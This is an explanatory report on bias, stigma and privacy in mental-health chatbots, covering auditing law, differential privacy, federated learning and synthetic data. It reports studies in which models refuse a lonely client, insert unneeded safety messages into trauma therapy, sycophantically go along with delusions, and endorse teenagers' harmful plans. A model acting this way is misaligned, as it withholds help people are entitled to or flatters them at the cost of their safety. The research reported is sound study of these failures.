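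Models have similar trouble outside mental health. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, describes a study that compared several models' estimates of people's moral values with survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries. The models overestimated how much people in Western countries cared about moral concerns and underestimated this for people elsewhere. The underestimates persisted when the researchers used local languages. Mohammad Atari, one of the researchers, thinks the likely causes are the training data and the way companies make chatbots "appropriate", which often relies on Western reviewers.

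Human judgments can carry such values. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* cites research finding that Delphi, a model fine-tuned on collections of moral judgments, put autonomy above community. Delphi had already been trained on general text, so the finding doesn't show how much of that preference came from the judgments.

Substitute data could still add to the default. CBT dialogues like those in CACTUS teach a model to look for errors in a client's thinking. If a client says her family would be ashamed to learn that she is depressed, the model may treat this as a distorted belief, even though she could be right. Practice with simulated users could also add to the default if those users have no particular background, like the simulated customers that matched Indian participants poorly.

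But substitute data could also reduce cultural bias. SimPsyDial based its clients on Chinese people's posts and Chinese counselors' role cards, so a model trained on it would at least have examples of Chinese families' problems, even though GPT-4 wrote the dialogue.

To find out which happens, a researcher could have local clients compare copies of a model trained on substitute sessions, on real local sessions, or on neither. Suppose they rated how well the advice fit their lives, with these invented results:

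- no extra training: 3.0
- substitute sessions: 3.3
- real local sessions: 3.9

The substitutes would have reduced the Western default, since 3.3 is higher than 3.0, but the model would still be 0.6 points worse than it could have been with real sessions. A second score of 2.7 would mean the substitutes had added to the default. The researcher would also need to track whether the clients got better, because people sometimes like familiar advice that doesn't help them.

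Even the 0.6 points wouldn't all be due to privacy law. Xu and Abdullah attribute the lack of clinical data outside English partly to privacy regulation, but also to a scarcity of online mental health communities. Bangladesh also has a severe shortage of mental health professionals, and therapy sessions that never took place can't supply training data, whatever the law allows. Faria and colleagues found hundreds of real requests for help without using any clinic's records, but most of them lacked a psychologist's answer.

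## How do models treat the groups whose data is protected?

In tests, language models have given stigmatizing answers about people with mental illness and unsafe replies to people in crisis. They have also treated ethnic minorities unequally, though in the most recent test they offered everyone about the same help, and the main difference was in how they explained a person's distress. Evidence about children comes mostly from adults posing as them. None of these tests shows that privacy rules caused the problems.

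At least four things could cause it, and each predicts something different:

- If the model has seen too few conversations with a group, training on more of them should help.
- If the behavior comes from general web text, it should already appear in the base model, before developers train it to hold conversations.
- If it comes from safety training, which teaches a model to avoid harmful replies, it should appear after that training and not before.
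- If it comes from the product's design, the same model should behave differently with other instructions, filters or features.

These causes can also combine. Several of the studies below changed a model's instructions, and one varied whose data a model learned from, but none compared the same model before and after safety training. Changing the instructions is also a limited test, because a model may have learned a bad habit from web text even if a new prompt removes it.

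### People with mental illness

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) adapted a US survey that measures stigma in people. The researchers gave five models descriptions of fictional people with schizophrenia, depression, alcohol dependence or ordinary daily troubles, then asked questions such as whether the model would be willing to work closely with the person described.

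A November 2024 version of GPT-4o gave stigmatizing answers about the three conditions 38% of the time, and Llama 3.1 405B did so 75% of the time. No model showed stigma toward people with ordinary troubles. Every model was always unwilling to have someone with alcohol dependence marry into the family. Bigger models weren't reliably better, since Llama 3.1 405B did worse overall than the 70B version.

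Many people hold such views, so the models could easily have picked them up from web text. But Moore and colleagues tested only finished chat models, so their results can't show when in training the models learned the stigma. They also note that survey answers may not reliably predict how a model behaves in a conversation.

Their second experiment is closer to a conversation. A psychiatrist on the team wrote ten messages, two for each of five symptoms. In one message, a client who has just lost a job asks about tall bridges, and a safe reply names no bridges. Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, while GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models did so less than 80% of the time.

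The models handled mania well and responded appropriately to suicidal thoughts about 80% of the time. They did worst with delusions, where GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B responded appropriately only about 45% of the time. When a client claimed to be dead, every model's reply included a request to hear more, but none included the fact that the client was alive.

There are some clues about the cause:

- Instructions based on clinical guidelines improved the replies dramatically, so product design matters. The figures above already include those instructions, though, so poor prompting can't explain all the failures.
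- Five commercial therapy chatbots responded appropriately only about half the time. The researchers couldn't see which instructions these products used, and each product answered only ten messages.
- One of the five, Serena, had learned from therapy transcripts. It handled the question about bridges safely but failed to tell the client who claimed to be dead that they were alive. Therapy data therefore doesn't guarantee safe replies, although Serena's transcripts may have included few clients with delusions.

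Moore and colleagues suspect that the models go along with delusions because of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Training on human ratings could encourage this, since people often like replies that agree with them. If so, adding more transcripts might help less than changing which replies get high ratings.

People with severe symptoms are also missing from trials of these products. The Therabot trial screened out anyone with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, and clinicians reviewed every message the chatbot sent. These precautions were sensible and unrelated to privacy law, but they mean the trial's good results can't show how Therabot would treat those people without clinician review. *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* (Cho et al., 2026) reviewed 20 studies of counseling chatbots and found none that reported independent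 clinical validation in real care.

### Fifteen kinds of ethical violation

*How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (2025) examined whole counseling sessions. Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues followed seven trained peer counselors for 18 months, until October 2024. The counselors wrote CBT instructions for GPT, Llama and Claude models and tested them in 110 sessions, acting as the clients themselves. Three licensed psychologists then reviewed 27 simulated sessions, in which a model answered clients' messages from real peer counseling. Those clients had agreed to make their anonymized conversations public.

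The researchers identified 15 kinds of violation in these 137 sessions and sorted them into five themes: ignoring the client's circumstances, poor collaboration, deceptive empathy, unfair discrimination, and poor handling of safety and crises. In one session, a client believed her father wished she had never been born, and the model reinforced the belief instead of examining it. In another, a client wrote about feeling lonely and depressed. The model replied that it could not help and suggested talking to someone else, which one psychologist described as a further rejection.

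The project shows what can go wrong but not how often. The clients in the 27 simulated sessions had originally written their messages to a human counselor, so they couldn't react to anything the model wrote. A client talking to the model might have corrected it or left.

Different violations probably have different causes. Iftikhar and colleagues suggest that generic advice comes partly from web text that mostly represents Western values. The refusal to help a lonely client looks more like the result of safety training or a filter. One peer counselor noticed that messages about abusive women often triggered a warning, while a similar message about a man did not. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model or the platform's moderation was responsible.

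### Can safety training make therapy worse?

*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, from April 2026, attributes the harm directly to safety training. Its main example is prolonged exposure, a trauma treatment in which a client recounts a memory aloud and stays with the distress. Four models answered 250 client messages from synthetic sessions, and three other models graded the replies.

The models nearly always acknowledged the client's distress, but they often undermined the treatment by telling the client to breathe slowly, notice the room or remember that they were safe. Between 34% and 42% of the replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite contained the words "you are safe". Gemini sometimes responded to a memory as if it were a current emergency. For example, it told a client who was describing a past hostage situation to follow the instructions of the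 authorities on the scene.

Safety training is a plausible cause, but the experiment did not include an otherwise identical model without it. The training data could also be the cause, since online advice about panic recommends slow breathing and the models may have seen few exposure sessions. The paper's most striking result, a sharp drop in quality at the highest level of risk, is based on only six messages. The paper also reports two different appropriateness scores for Sonnet at that level, 0.72 in one table and 0.33 in another.

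A second test used CBT exercises, in which the models had to challenge an unhelpful thought and offer a more balanced one. For 29 of the exercises, the researchers added a mention of serious distress, such as thoughts of self-harm. The paper concludes that the same pattern appeared in both treatments, but the results don't fit that well:

| Model | Exposure therapy | CBT exercises with added distress |
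|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Best of the four | Judges flagged safety messages in 31% of replies |
| Qwen 3.5 | Often interrupted the memory | Almost unaffected |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Often interrupted the memory | Almost unaffected |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Often interrupted the memory | Left 29% of the exercises incomplete |

If safety training is the cause, its effect must depend heavily on the model and the task. It's also debatable whether Sonnet's behavior was a failure. The instructions told it to add crisis resources only if the danger was imminent, but many clinicians would want to check on a client who had just mentioned self-harm.

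Moore and colleagues criticize models for missing danger, while this paper criticizes them for reacting to danger that isn't there. Simply adding or removing safety training wouldn't solve both problems, because a model has to recognize when a user is describing a memory rather than an emergency, and when a question about bridges signals danger rather than an interest in sightseeing.

### Signs of depression in Black and White Americans' posts

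The most direct test of the missing-data explanation used simple prediction models instead of chatbots. For *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (2024), Rai, Stade and colleagues recruited 868 Facebook users in the United States, half Black and half White. The two groups were similar in age and gender. Participants filled in a depression questionnaire and shared their posts. The researchers then trained models to predict the questionnaire scores from the posts, using similar amounts of text from each group.

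The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores for one set of models, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship:

| Model trained on posts by | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Black participants | 0.204 | 0.126 |

A correlation of 0.392 means that the predictions account for about 15% of the variation in scores. At 0.126, they account for less than 2%. The results for Black participants were just as poor when the model was trained on Black people's posts, which suggests that the usual reliance on White people's data is not the only problem.

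Part of the reason is that familiar signs of depression worked for one group but not the other. White participants with more severe depression used words such as "I" and "me" more often, but Black participants did not. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in ways they didn't measure, such as tone of voice.

*Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?* (De Freitas, 2024) offers another explanation. Facebook posts are public, and people who expect prejudice may talk about depression only in private. If so, the missing data is private conversation, which privacy rules protect, and more public posts from Black users would help little. The Facebook study can't settle this. It had only a few hundred people in each group, so a much larger dataset might still have helped.

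### Unequal empathy

In *Can AI Relate*, Gabriel, Puri and colleagues (2024) had a June 2023 version of GPT-4 reply to posts from Reddit mental health forums. They also had GPT-4 guess each poster's race, and they measured the empathy of the replies with small models trained to recognize it. GPT-4's replies were 2% to 15% less empathetic to posters it took to be Black than to posters it took to be White or whose race it couldn't guess.

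Human commenters had a similar gap. Their replies had an average empathy score of 0.447 for posters GPT-4 classified as Black and 0.503 for those it classified as White, a difference of 11%. A model could therefore have learned the gap from forums like these. With one prompt, GPT-4's replies to posters it classified as Asian were 17% less empathetic than its replies to those it classified as White, compared with 12% for human commenters.

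The researchers also added clues about the writer to 11 posts that had none, such as a statement that the writer was a 32-year-old Black woman. GPT-4's average empathy score was 0.53 for the original posts and between 0.47 and 0.55 for the altered ones, with no clear pattern by race. So stating the writer's race didn't reproduce the gap found in the real posts. That gap may come from differences in what people wrote about or how they wrote it. The empathy measure may also work less well on some subjects, or the sample may have been too small, since it had only 47 posts from people GPT-4 took to be White.

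When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider the poster's race, gender and age, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The same instruction didn't work reliably for the other models. So instructions can reduce unequal treatment in some models, whatever caused it.

An automatic empathy score may also differ from how empathetic people find a reply. In *The Pursuit of Empathy* (2025), non-White participants rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies at 3.81 on average, and White participants rated them at 3.53. The differences were not statistically significant, but they appeared across several models. These ratings reflect how people judged the replies, not whether the models replied differently to each group, so they don't contradict Gabriel and colleagues.

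### Follow-ups from 2025 and 2026

Newer tests cover medical decisions as well as tone. Sakai and colleagues summarize an experiment by Bouguettaya and colleagues (2025) in which four models read psychiatric cases that mentioned the patient's race, hinted at it or left it out. The diagnoses mostly stayed the same, but the recommended treatment often changed when the patient was African American.

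*Dr. Bias* (2025) summarizes Omar and colleagues' test of nine models. The models were more likely to recommend a mental health assessment when a patient was Black and either homeless or transgender. An extra assessment might help someone whose depression would otherwise go unnoticed, or it might reflect a stereotype. Researchers can't tell which without knowing what care each patient should have received.

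Differences in style are even harder to judge. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) reports that models from four families varied their empathy depending on a user's stated culture, age and gender. In its example, a man from an English-speaking culture got a reply focused on solving the problem, which some men would prefer and others would find dismissive.

The most detailed recent test is in *CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026). It used 1,307 social media posts about distress, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, none of which mentioned the writer's identity. The researchers added one sentence to the start of each post, such as "I'm Black," "I'm White" or "I'm a student," and six models answered every version.

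The models recognized suicide risk and provided crisis resources almost equally often whichever identity the writer stated, with differences under two percentage points within each model. But their explanations for the distress changed with the stated identity. On the self-harm posts, Gemini 3.8 Flash blamed the distress on a marginalized identity 8.7% of the time and on a majority identity 0.3%. For immigrants, the figure was 34%.

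A model's reply to a post about rent, a relationship and recovery from surgery mentioned "financial worries" when the post began "I'm White." When the post began "I'm an immigrant," the same sentence of the reply instead mentioned "your immigration status," which the writer had not connected to their distress. The models gave immigrants a resource specific to their identity less than 3% of the time, compared with 15% to 28% for LGBTQ+ writers.

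The models seem to have learned that immigrants often face hardship, and they apply that general fact to a person who may have other problems. This doesn't look like a simple shortage of data about immigrants. The models could easily have learned this from web text, although Goel and colleagues didn't test where it came from.

Beginning a message with "I'm a student" or "I'm a teacher" rarely had this effect (1.4% at most). This weakens the possible objection that the model had some reason to treat "I'm an immigrant" as relevant because people don't usually begin that way unless it matters. The explanation might be correct for some writers, but the model used it without checking whether it applied.

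A more detailed prompt, developed with a clinician, nearly removed the pattern. With that prompt, the models blamed the writer's identity less than 1% of the time on average and provided crisis resources in 93% to 100% of replies. They also mentioned the writer's identity less often overall, which could make the replies worse for someone whose distress comes from discrimination.

*How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (September 2026) found a similar result in a smaller test. It compared 450 replies to questions that described the person as LGBTQIA+, as straight, or as neither. It found discriminatory treatment in two observations, both with a stated LGBTQIA+ identity. In one, the model made general assumptions about how gay men cope with problems.

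### Children

There is less evidence on children, partly because exposing a distressed child to a chatbot that might give dangerous advice would be unethical. Two tests from 2025 therefore used fictional teenagers.

The psychiatrist Andrew Clark presented ten therapy and companion chatbots with three fictional teenagers. Each teenager proposed two bad ideas, such as dropping out of school or avoiding all human contact for a month. The chatbots endorsed the ideas in 19 of 60 cases (32%), and no chatbot opposed all six. In a JAMA Network Open study, Brewster and colleagues tested chatbots with simulated health emergencies and found that companion chatbots handled them worse than general-purpose assistants.

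That difference suggests that product design matters, since a companion that always agrees may keep users coming back. But companions and assistants often run on different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of design. Clark's test also didn't include the same requests from an adult, so it shows that some chatbots are unsafe for a teenager, but not that they treat teenagers worse than adults.

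An adult writing as a teenager may explain a problem more clearly than a real teenager would. Invented teenagers also can't represent younger children, who may not mention their age or have the words for what is wrong. Concern about young users grew after a 14-year-old user of Character.AI died by suicide in 2024. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* notes that legal action followed. But a single case can't show how chatbots usually treat children or whether missing training data affects that treatment.

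### The auditing problem

An auditor must know who belongs to each group to find out whether a chatbot treats one worse than another. Privacy rules can remove this information along with the rest of a person's data. Gabriel and colleagues had to guess race because people rarely volunteer such details and public research data often has them removed. Rai and colleagues write that researchers often fail, or are unable, to measure race.

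A medical record may leave out a patient's race even when the law allows it. HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers doesn't include race, so a US clinic can keep it in a de-identified record. But the clinic may never have asked, or it may leave race out to be safe. In Europe, ethnic origin and health are both sensitive data, so even asking about either requires a legal justification.

Guessing makes unequal treatment look smaller. Take the earlier model that errs in 5% of conversations with group A and 20% of conversations with group B, where 80% of users are in A. Suppose a program guesses the right group for 90% of the people in each. It would put 26% of users in group B, of whom 18 points really belong there and 8 points don't. The error rates would appear to be

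guessed B: (0.18 × 20% + 0.08 × 5%) / 0.26 = 15.4%

guessed A: (0.72 × 5% + 0.02 × 20%) / 0.74 = 5.4%

The apparent gap is 10 points, but the real one is 15. This assumes that the program's wrong guesses are unrelated to how well the model treats someone. If the program recognizes mainly those members of group B whose dialect the model also misunderstands, the apparent gap could be larger than the real one.

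The guesses are also hard to check, because only the posters could have confirmed their race. In *Can AI Relate*, GPT-4 and one of the researchers agreed on race for 94 of 100 posts, but the researcher was judging from the same text.

Auditors can solve that problem by asking volunteers, as Rai and colleagues did, but the sample is usually small and limited to people willing to answer. If an auditor has 20 conversations from group B and finds errors in four, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

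An auditor can avoid personal labels by adding an identity to otherwise identical messages, as Goel and colleagues did. This shows how a model reacts to the statement "I'm Black," but not how it reacts to the other ways people's messages differ. *Can AI Relate* found a clearer gap in real posts than in altered ones, so an auditor who used only altered posts might have missed it.

Sometimes there is no real population data to compare with. Keough found no US federal benchmark for depression scores among transgender adults, and no usable one for multiracial adults.

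The maker of a general-audience chatbot has duties under COPPA only if it actually knows that a user is under 13, which gives it a reason not to ask users' ages. If it doesn't ask, it can't compare how the chatbot treats children and adults.

### The EU's exception for finding bias

The EU's AI Act tries to solve part of this problem. As adopted in 2024, Article 10(5) let providers of "high-risk" AI systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under several conditions:

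- The provider must strictly need the data, and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, must not be good enough.
- The provider must secure the data, limit its reuse and keep it from other parties.
- The provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the storage period has ended, whichever comes first.
- The provider must record why it needed the data.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, moved this exception to a new Article 4a. It also extended the exception to other AI systems and models, and to organizations that use them. The European Commission had proposed replacing "strictly necessary" with "necessary" for high-risk systems, but lawmakers kept "strictly necessary."

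The extension matters for mental health because it can help developers of general-purpose chatbots look for bias, which the original exception would not have done. A chatbot that people tell about their panic attacks probably isn't in the high-risk category. In medicine, that category mainly covers devices that need an outside assessment, although *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* describes healthcare AI as high-risk by default.

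The best argument for the exception is that the alternatives often fail. Guessed labels can hide part of a gap between groups, and simulated users can hide all of it. In the customer service experiment by Seshadri and colleagues, tests with simulated customers did not show that the agent served speakers of African American English worse. A rule that prevents companies from collecting real labels would then protect people's privacy but leave them with worse service.

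The main argument against it is that an audit creates a new risk for the people it is meant to help. To compare error rates, a company might have to link users' ethnicity or sexual orientation to conversations about their mental health. A leak of that file could do more harm than the bias. Extending the exception also lets many more companies hold such files, and each company initially decides for itself whether it strictly needs them. Critics can add that companies are already allowed to use sensitive data with explicit consent, so they could recruit volunteers instead.

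Volunteers seem the better choice when enough people agree to take part, because they know what the company will do with their answers. But they may not be representative. The exception is most useful when they aren't, but the company must still obtain the labels lawfully, and most users have never told a chatbot their ethnicity.

Two of the safeguards also make audits harder. One bars the company from sharing the data with other parties, which protects users but could prevent independent researchers from checking the company's results. The other requires the company to delete the data after correcting the bias, so it may have to collect the data again when it updates the model. The exception changes little for children, because age is not one of the sensitive categories in Article 9 of the GDPR.

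## Can developers protect privacy and still learn from the right people?

Developers can do both to some extent, but the methods that protect patients best tend to reduce the influence of small groups. Developers can judge each method by what an attacker who sees the model or the released data could learn about a person, and by whether small groups still affect how the model behaves. Deleting every transcript, for example, would keep an attacker from learning anything about the patients, but it would also keep small groups from affecting the model.

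### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the result of a computation. Let D be a set of therapy transcripts, and D′ the same set with one transcript added or removed. M is a training method that uses some randomness, and S is any set of models that it could produce. The method is differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

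A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure, such as one in 100,000. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a client's transcript is in the training data. Leaving δ aside, seeing the trained model can raise that estimate to at most 73% at ε = 1, 88% at ε = 2 and 98% at ε = 4.

The guarantee usually applies to each record separately, not to all of a person's records together. If a client has 20 transcripts and ε is 1 for each, the bound for the client is ε = 20, which is practically no protection. The guarantee also doesn't stop a model from learning general patterns. If a model learns from other people that a certain way of writing often goes with alcohol dependence, an attacker can use that pattern to guess whether someone who refused to take part is dependent on alcohol.

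Developers usually get this guarantee with a training method called DP-SGD. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, set out its steps:

1. For each example in a small batch, calculate the gradient g, which shows how to change the model's weights to reduce its error on that example.
2. Shorten any gradient that is longer than a limit C. This is clipping: clip(g) = g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).
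3. Average the clipped gradients, add random noise, and update the weights.

Clipping limits how far one example can move the model, and the noise hides the movement that remains.

### Why rare groups lose more

In an invented batch of 100 examples, 95 come from a common group and 5 from a rare one. The model handles the common group fairly well, so each of those examples has a short gradient, with length 0.5. It handles the rare group badly, so each of those has a long gradient, with length 4. We assume that the two groups affect separate parts of the model, that the limit C is 1, and that the noise in each part has a standard deviation of 5.

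| | Common group | Rare group |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull before clipping | 95 × 0.5 = 47.5 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Total pull after clipping | 47.5 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Pull compared with the noise | 9.5 times as large | The same size |
| Chance that noise reverses the update | Almost none | 16% |

Clipping removes three quarters of the rare group's influence and none of the common group's. The noise then pushes the rare group's part of the model in the wrong direction in about one step in six. More training steps would average out some of the noise, but each step also weakens the privacy guarantee. Adding more people would help without weakening it. With ten times as many people from both groups, a batch ten times as large and the same noise, the rare group's influence would be 50, or ten times the noise.

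Zhang and colleagues credit Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2019) with first showing this unequal effect in trained models, where accuracy fell much more for minority classes than for majority ones. Zhang and colleagues' analysis of small image models suggests this happens because a model often has to memorize an unusual example to handle similar ones correctly, and DP-SGD works by preventing memorization. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) also derives higher error rates for underrepresented groups.

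The size of the effect may depend on how carefully developers train the model. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) describes research from 2023 suggesting that the unequal effect appears mainly when developers reuse settings chosen for ordinary training. Finding better settings takes more training runs, though, and those runs can also leak information if they use private data.

The evidence for language models is thinner. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) tested VaultGemma, a small Google model pretrained with DP-SGD at ε = 2. VaultGemma showed less preference for stereotyped sentences than two similar models trained without differential privacy, but it wasn't reliably less biased when writing text, answering questions or making predictions about people. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of differential privacy, because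 one of the other models came from a newer family and the other was twice as large.

Tenorio and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which adding differential privacy during fine-tuning made stereotyped output more common, because examples that contradicted the stereotype had less influence. This setup is closer to what a clinic would do with its transcripts, but none of these studies tested a counseling model.

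### Federated learning

Federated learning lets clinics that cannot pool their transcripts train a model together. Each clinic keeps its transcripts, trains a copy of the model on them, and sends the changed weights to a central server. The server averages the weights and returns the result for another round. Each clinic still needs a lawful basis for using its own transcripts.

Federated training keeps transcripts off the server, but an attacker may still learn about one from the model's weights. Xue, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models* with MindChat, a counseling model trained on synthetic dialogues. They based the dialogues on about 11,000 texts about help-seekers' situations from two public counseling websites. After federated training alone, an attack that tried to tell training dialogues from others scored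 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Adding differential privacy at ε = 1 lowered the score only to 0.72, and a second attack did slightly better with the added noise than without it. The protection may have been weak because the paper's formula sets the noise for a single update. Privacy losses add up over rounds, so training for many rounds gives a much larger total ε.

Federated learning can bring in groups that one clinic rarely sees. When Xue and colleagues trained a model with six simulated sites that covered different problems, GPT-4o gave it an average score of 2.13 out of 2.25. The model scored 2.06 with six sites that covered the same problem and 1.99 with one site. The differences are small and come from an AI judge, but they suggest that sites covering different problems help more than the same number of sites covering one problem.

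The usual averaging rule gives small sites little influence because it weights each site by its number of examples. A clinic for deaf patients with 100 of 2,000 transcripts would get 5% of the weight. The developer also can't read the transcripts, so it is harder to notice that a group is missing or that a site has labeled its data badly.

### Is synthetic data private by construction?

Companies and researchers often treat synthetic data as private because it describes nobody in particular. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*, searched papers from three major AI conferences for this reasoning. At one, ICML 2025, only a small minority of the papers that used synthetic data supported their privacy language with a formal guarantee or a simulated attack. The search used rules to detect certain language, so it shows how researchers argue for privacy, not how much their data leaks.

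The claim that synthetic data protects privacy is reasonable if no real person's record went into the data. Lee and colleagues can make it for PSY-STEP, which started from problems that crowdworkers described. The claim fails if the generator was trained on real records or given them in its prompt. Reviewers can look for copied details, as the PsyDial experts did, but an attacker may be able to breach privacy without them.

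In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. In *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026), Sun, Schlegel and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on real records and used it to generate synthetic ones. They repeated this 100 times for each setting, including the target record in the training data in about half of the runs. The attacker had access to the target record, the synthetic text and sometimes extra reference data, but not the model's weights.

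Without differential privacy, the best attack identified 53% of the unusual posts about drug side effects that had been in the training data, and wrongly flagged at most 5% of those that had not. For hospital discharge summaries, it identified 28% of patients with eight or more related conditions. These figures are somewhat too high because Sun and colleagues picked the best of 32 attack measures after seeing the results. But an attack that chose its measures without using the test results did nearly as well on three of the four datasets.

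Differential privacy removed most of this leakage. It lowered the best attack's average score from 0.80 to 0.59, though at ε = 4 the attack still identified 18% of the unusual discharge summaries. Some of the remaining apparent leakage is probably due to chance, because the reported rate for unusual financial news items at ε = 0.5 was 16%, which is above the guarantee's limit even on a generous reading (about 14%).

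The researchers also report that, with differential privacy, a tenth of the records carried about 40% of the remaining risk. That share could arise by chance, because each test scored only 19 to 36 records. If 30 records had random scores on a bell curve, the top three would hold about 42% of the positive total.

A more direct comparison tested unusual and randomly chosen records together. Without differential privacy, the attack identified 50% of the unusual EU legal documents and 12% of the random ones. In a test on the posts about side effects with differential privacy, it identified 7% of the unusual posts and 3% of the random ones. Those rates are too close to tell apart, although the attack still tended to rank the unusual posts higher. So people with unusual histories face more risk than others when a generator lacks differential privacy, and probably still face more risk with it,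 but by a smaller margin.

Leakage also depends on how developers make the data. Two methods that guided a model without fine-tuning leaked far less, with best scores between 0.58 and 0.64 before any privacy noise.

Some methods protect people who write unusual messages by leaving those messages out. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) defines a text as infrequent if fewer than a set number of texts in the dataset have a similar meaning. Its method aims to produce nothing close to an infrequent text. If the threshold is 20 and only 12 clients have written about hearing voices, the synthetic data should contain nothing like their messages. This protects the 12 clients well, but a model trained on the synthetic data learns nothing from them.

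Generating each group's data separately doesn't solve this. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) found that separate modeling generally made the quality of synthetic data more equal between groups. But under strong differential privacy, it put the smaller group at a disadvantage because the noise was large relative to its small amount of data.

### What one conversation gives away

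A transcript can reveal a lot about a person without containing their name. For *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) drew 240 profiles from a US health survey and had Claude play each person in a chat about their troubles, with instructions to treat personal information as private. GPT-5.4 played the chatbot, then read each conversation and guessed 21 facts about the person, such as age, occupation and diagnosis.

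GPT-5.4 recovered 33% of the average profile with one guess per fact and 41% with three. With three guesses, it got at least one of six sensitive mental health facts right in 239 conversations and all six in 108. It recovered 15 of the 21 facts from the most revealing conversation. They described a married 43-year-old woman with a child, a master's degree, a medical job in a hospital, anxiety and depression.

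Some of these guesses were easy. One of the six sensitive facts, distress level, had only three possible values, so three guesses could cover them all. But real clients may reveal more facts that help identify them. In a set of real counseling transcripts, 88% revealed something about the client's age, compared with 47% of the simulated chats.

The experiment measured what a reader can infer from a conversation, not what leaks from a trained model. Its results matter for developers who share transcripts after removing names. They also matter for anyone who uses the finished chatbot, because differential privacy and federated learning protect the training data, not the new messages users send to the company.

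### Asking and paying people

If a group is missing from the data, the most direct solution is to ask its members to take part. A developer with 20 conversations from group B could recruit 180 more. Recruiting does better on the second test than any of the technical methods, and it reduces the disadvantage that differential privacy creates for the group. Consent means that people accepted a risk, but it doesn't stop an attacker, so the developer still has to limit access to the data and test the model for leaks.

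Payment affects who agrees to share their conversations. A clinic that pays nothing will mostly hear from people with time to spare, but if it pays a lot, someone who is behind on rent may hand over conversations they would rather keep private. A client may also worry that refusing will affect their care, especially if their own therapist asks.

A clinic can reduce this pressure by having someone outside the treatment team ask, and by paying clients a fixed amount for their time, however much they reveal. Clients should be able to read their transcripts, cut passages, and keep the money if they withdraw. Withdrawal works best before training, because removing one person's influence from a trained model generally means training it again.

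Community organizations can negotiate terms that an individual client could not, such as who may use the data and who profits from it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built speech recognition from recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud, and it controls who may use those recordings. But these recordings reveal much less personal information than therapy sessions do, and none of the counseling projects covered so far reported giving clients' communities this kind of control.

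Community representatives may not speak for everyone. A committee of respected elders might not recruit someone the community has rejected, such as the gay writer in the CultureCare posts. Transcripts also describe relatives who never consented, such as the mother of a client who agreed to share her own story.

### Matching public statistics

A developer can also calibrate a simulated population, adjusting it until it matches published statistics. National averages reveal almost nothing about any one person, so this method poses little privacy risk. How well the simulated population represents small groups depends on what the statistics cover.

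Developers can draw the profiles from a survey, as Wang and colleagues did. This lets them control who is represented, but not how the simulated clients talk. The simulated clients revealed how depressed they were in 86% of conversations, compared with 27% of the real transcripts, and their moods changed much less from message to message. The real transcripts came from public counseling sessions, so actual chatbot users might differ from both.

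Developers could also generate simulated people first and reweight them afterwards, but Keough's depression scores show the limits of this approach. Only 3.7% of DeepSeek-V3's simulated cisgender people scored 4 or less, compared with 77% of real adults, so each of these low scorers would have to count about 21 times. The data would then consist mostly of a few people repeated, and reweighting could not add the missing severe cases.

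Weights also don't change what a simulated person says, and some groups, such as transgender adults, have no public statistic to calibrate against. Calibration is therefore better suited to planning and rough tests than to training.

### A choice for one clinic

Suppose a US clinic wants a chatbot to support adults with depression between appointments. The clinic has 3,000 typed sessions from patients who agreed to their use. People who switch between Spanish and English make up 20% of its patients but only 4% of the sessions. None of the sessions involve psychosis.

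The clinic should probably start with an existing model and instructions written by its clinicians, and use the real sessions only for testing. A model can't leak transcripts that it never learned from, and better instructions helped considerably in the tests by Moore and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues. If the chatbot still does badly, the clinic can choose a method for each gap:

| Gap | Method | Main risk |
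|---|---|---|
| Few bilingual clients | Paid sessions with bilingual volunteers, planned with a local organization | Pressure to agree, or volunteers who differ from other clients |
| No one with psychosis | Dialogues written by clinicians, and a rule that hands such users to a person | Clinicians may imagine the symptoms wrongly |
| Too few sessions overall | Federated learning with other clinics, plus differential privacy | Noise hides what small groups could teach the model |
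| Test sessions don't match the patients | Weights based on the clinic's own patient numbers | Each bilingual session counts five times, and so does each error |

The clinic should add synthetic dialogues only if it can show that they improve replies to real clients. If it bases them on its own records, it can keep those records away from other companies by running the generator on its own computers, as Vu and colleagues did for SQPsych. Running the generator locally doesn't show that the dialogues are safe to publish.

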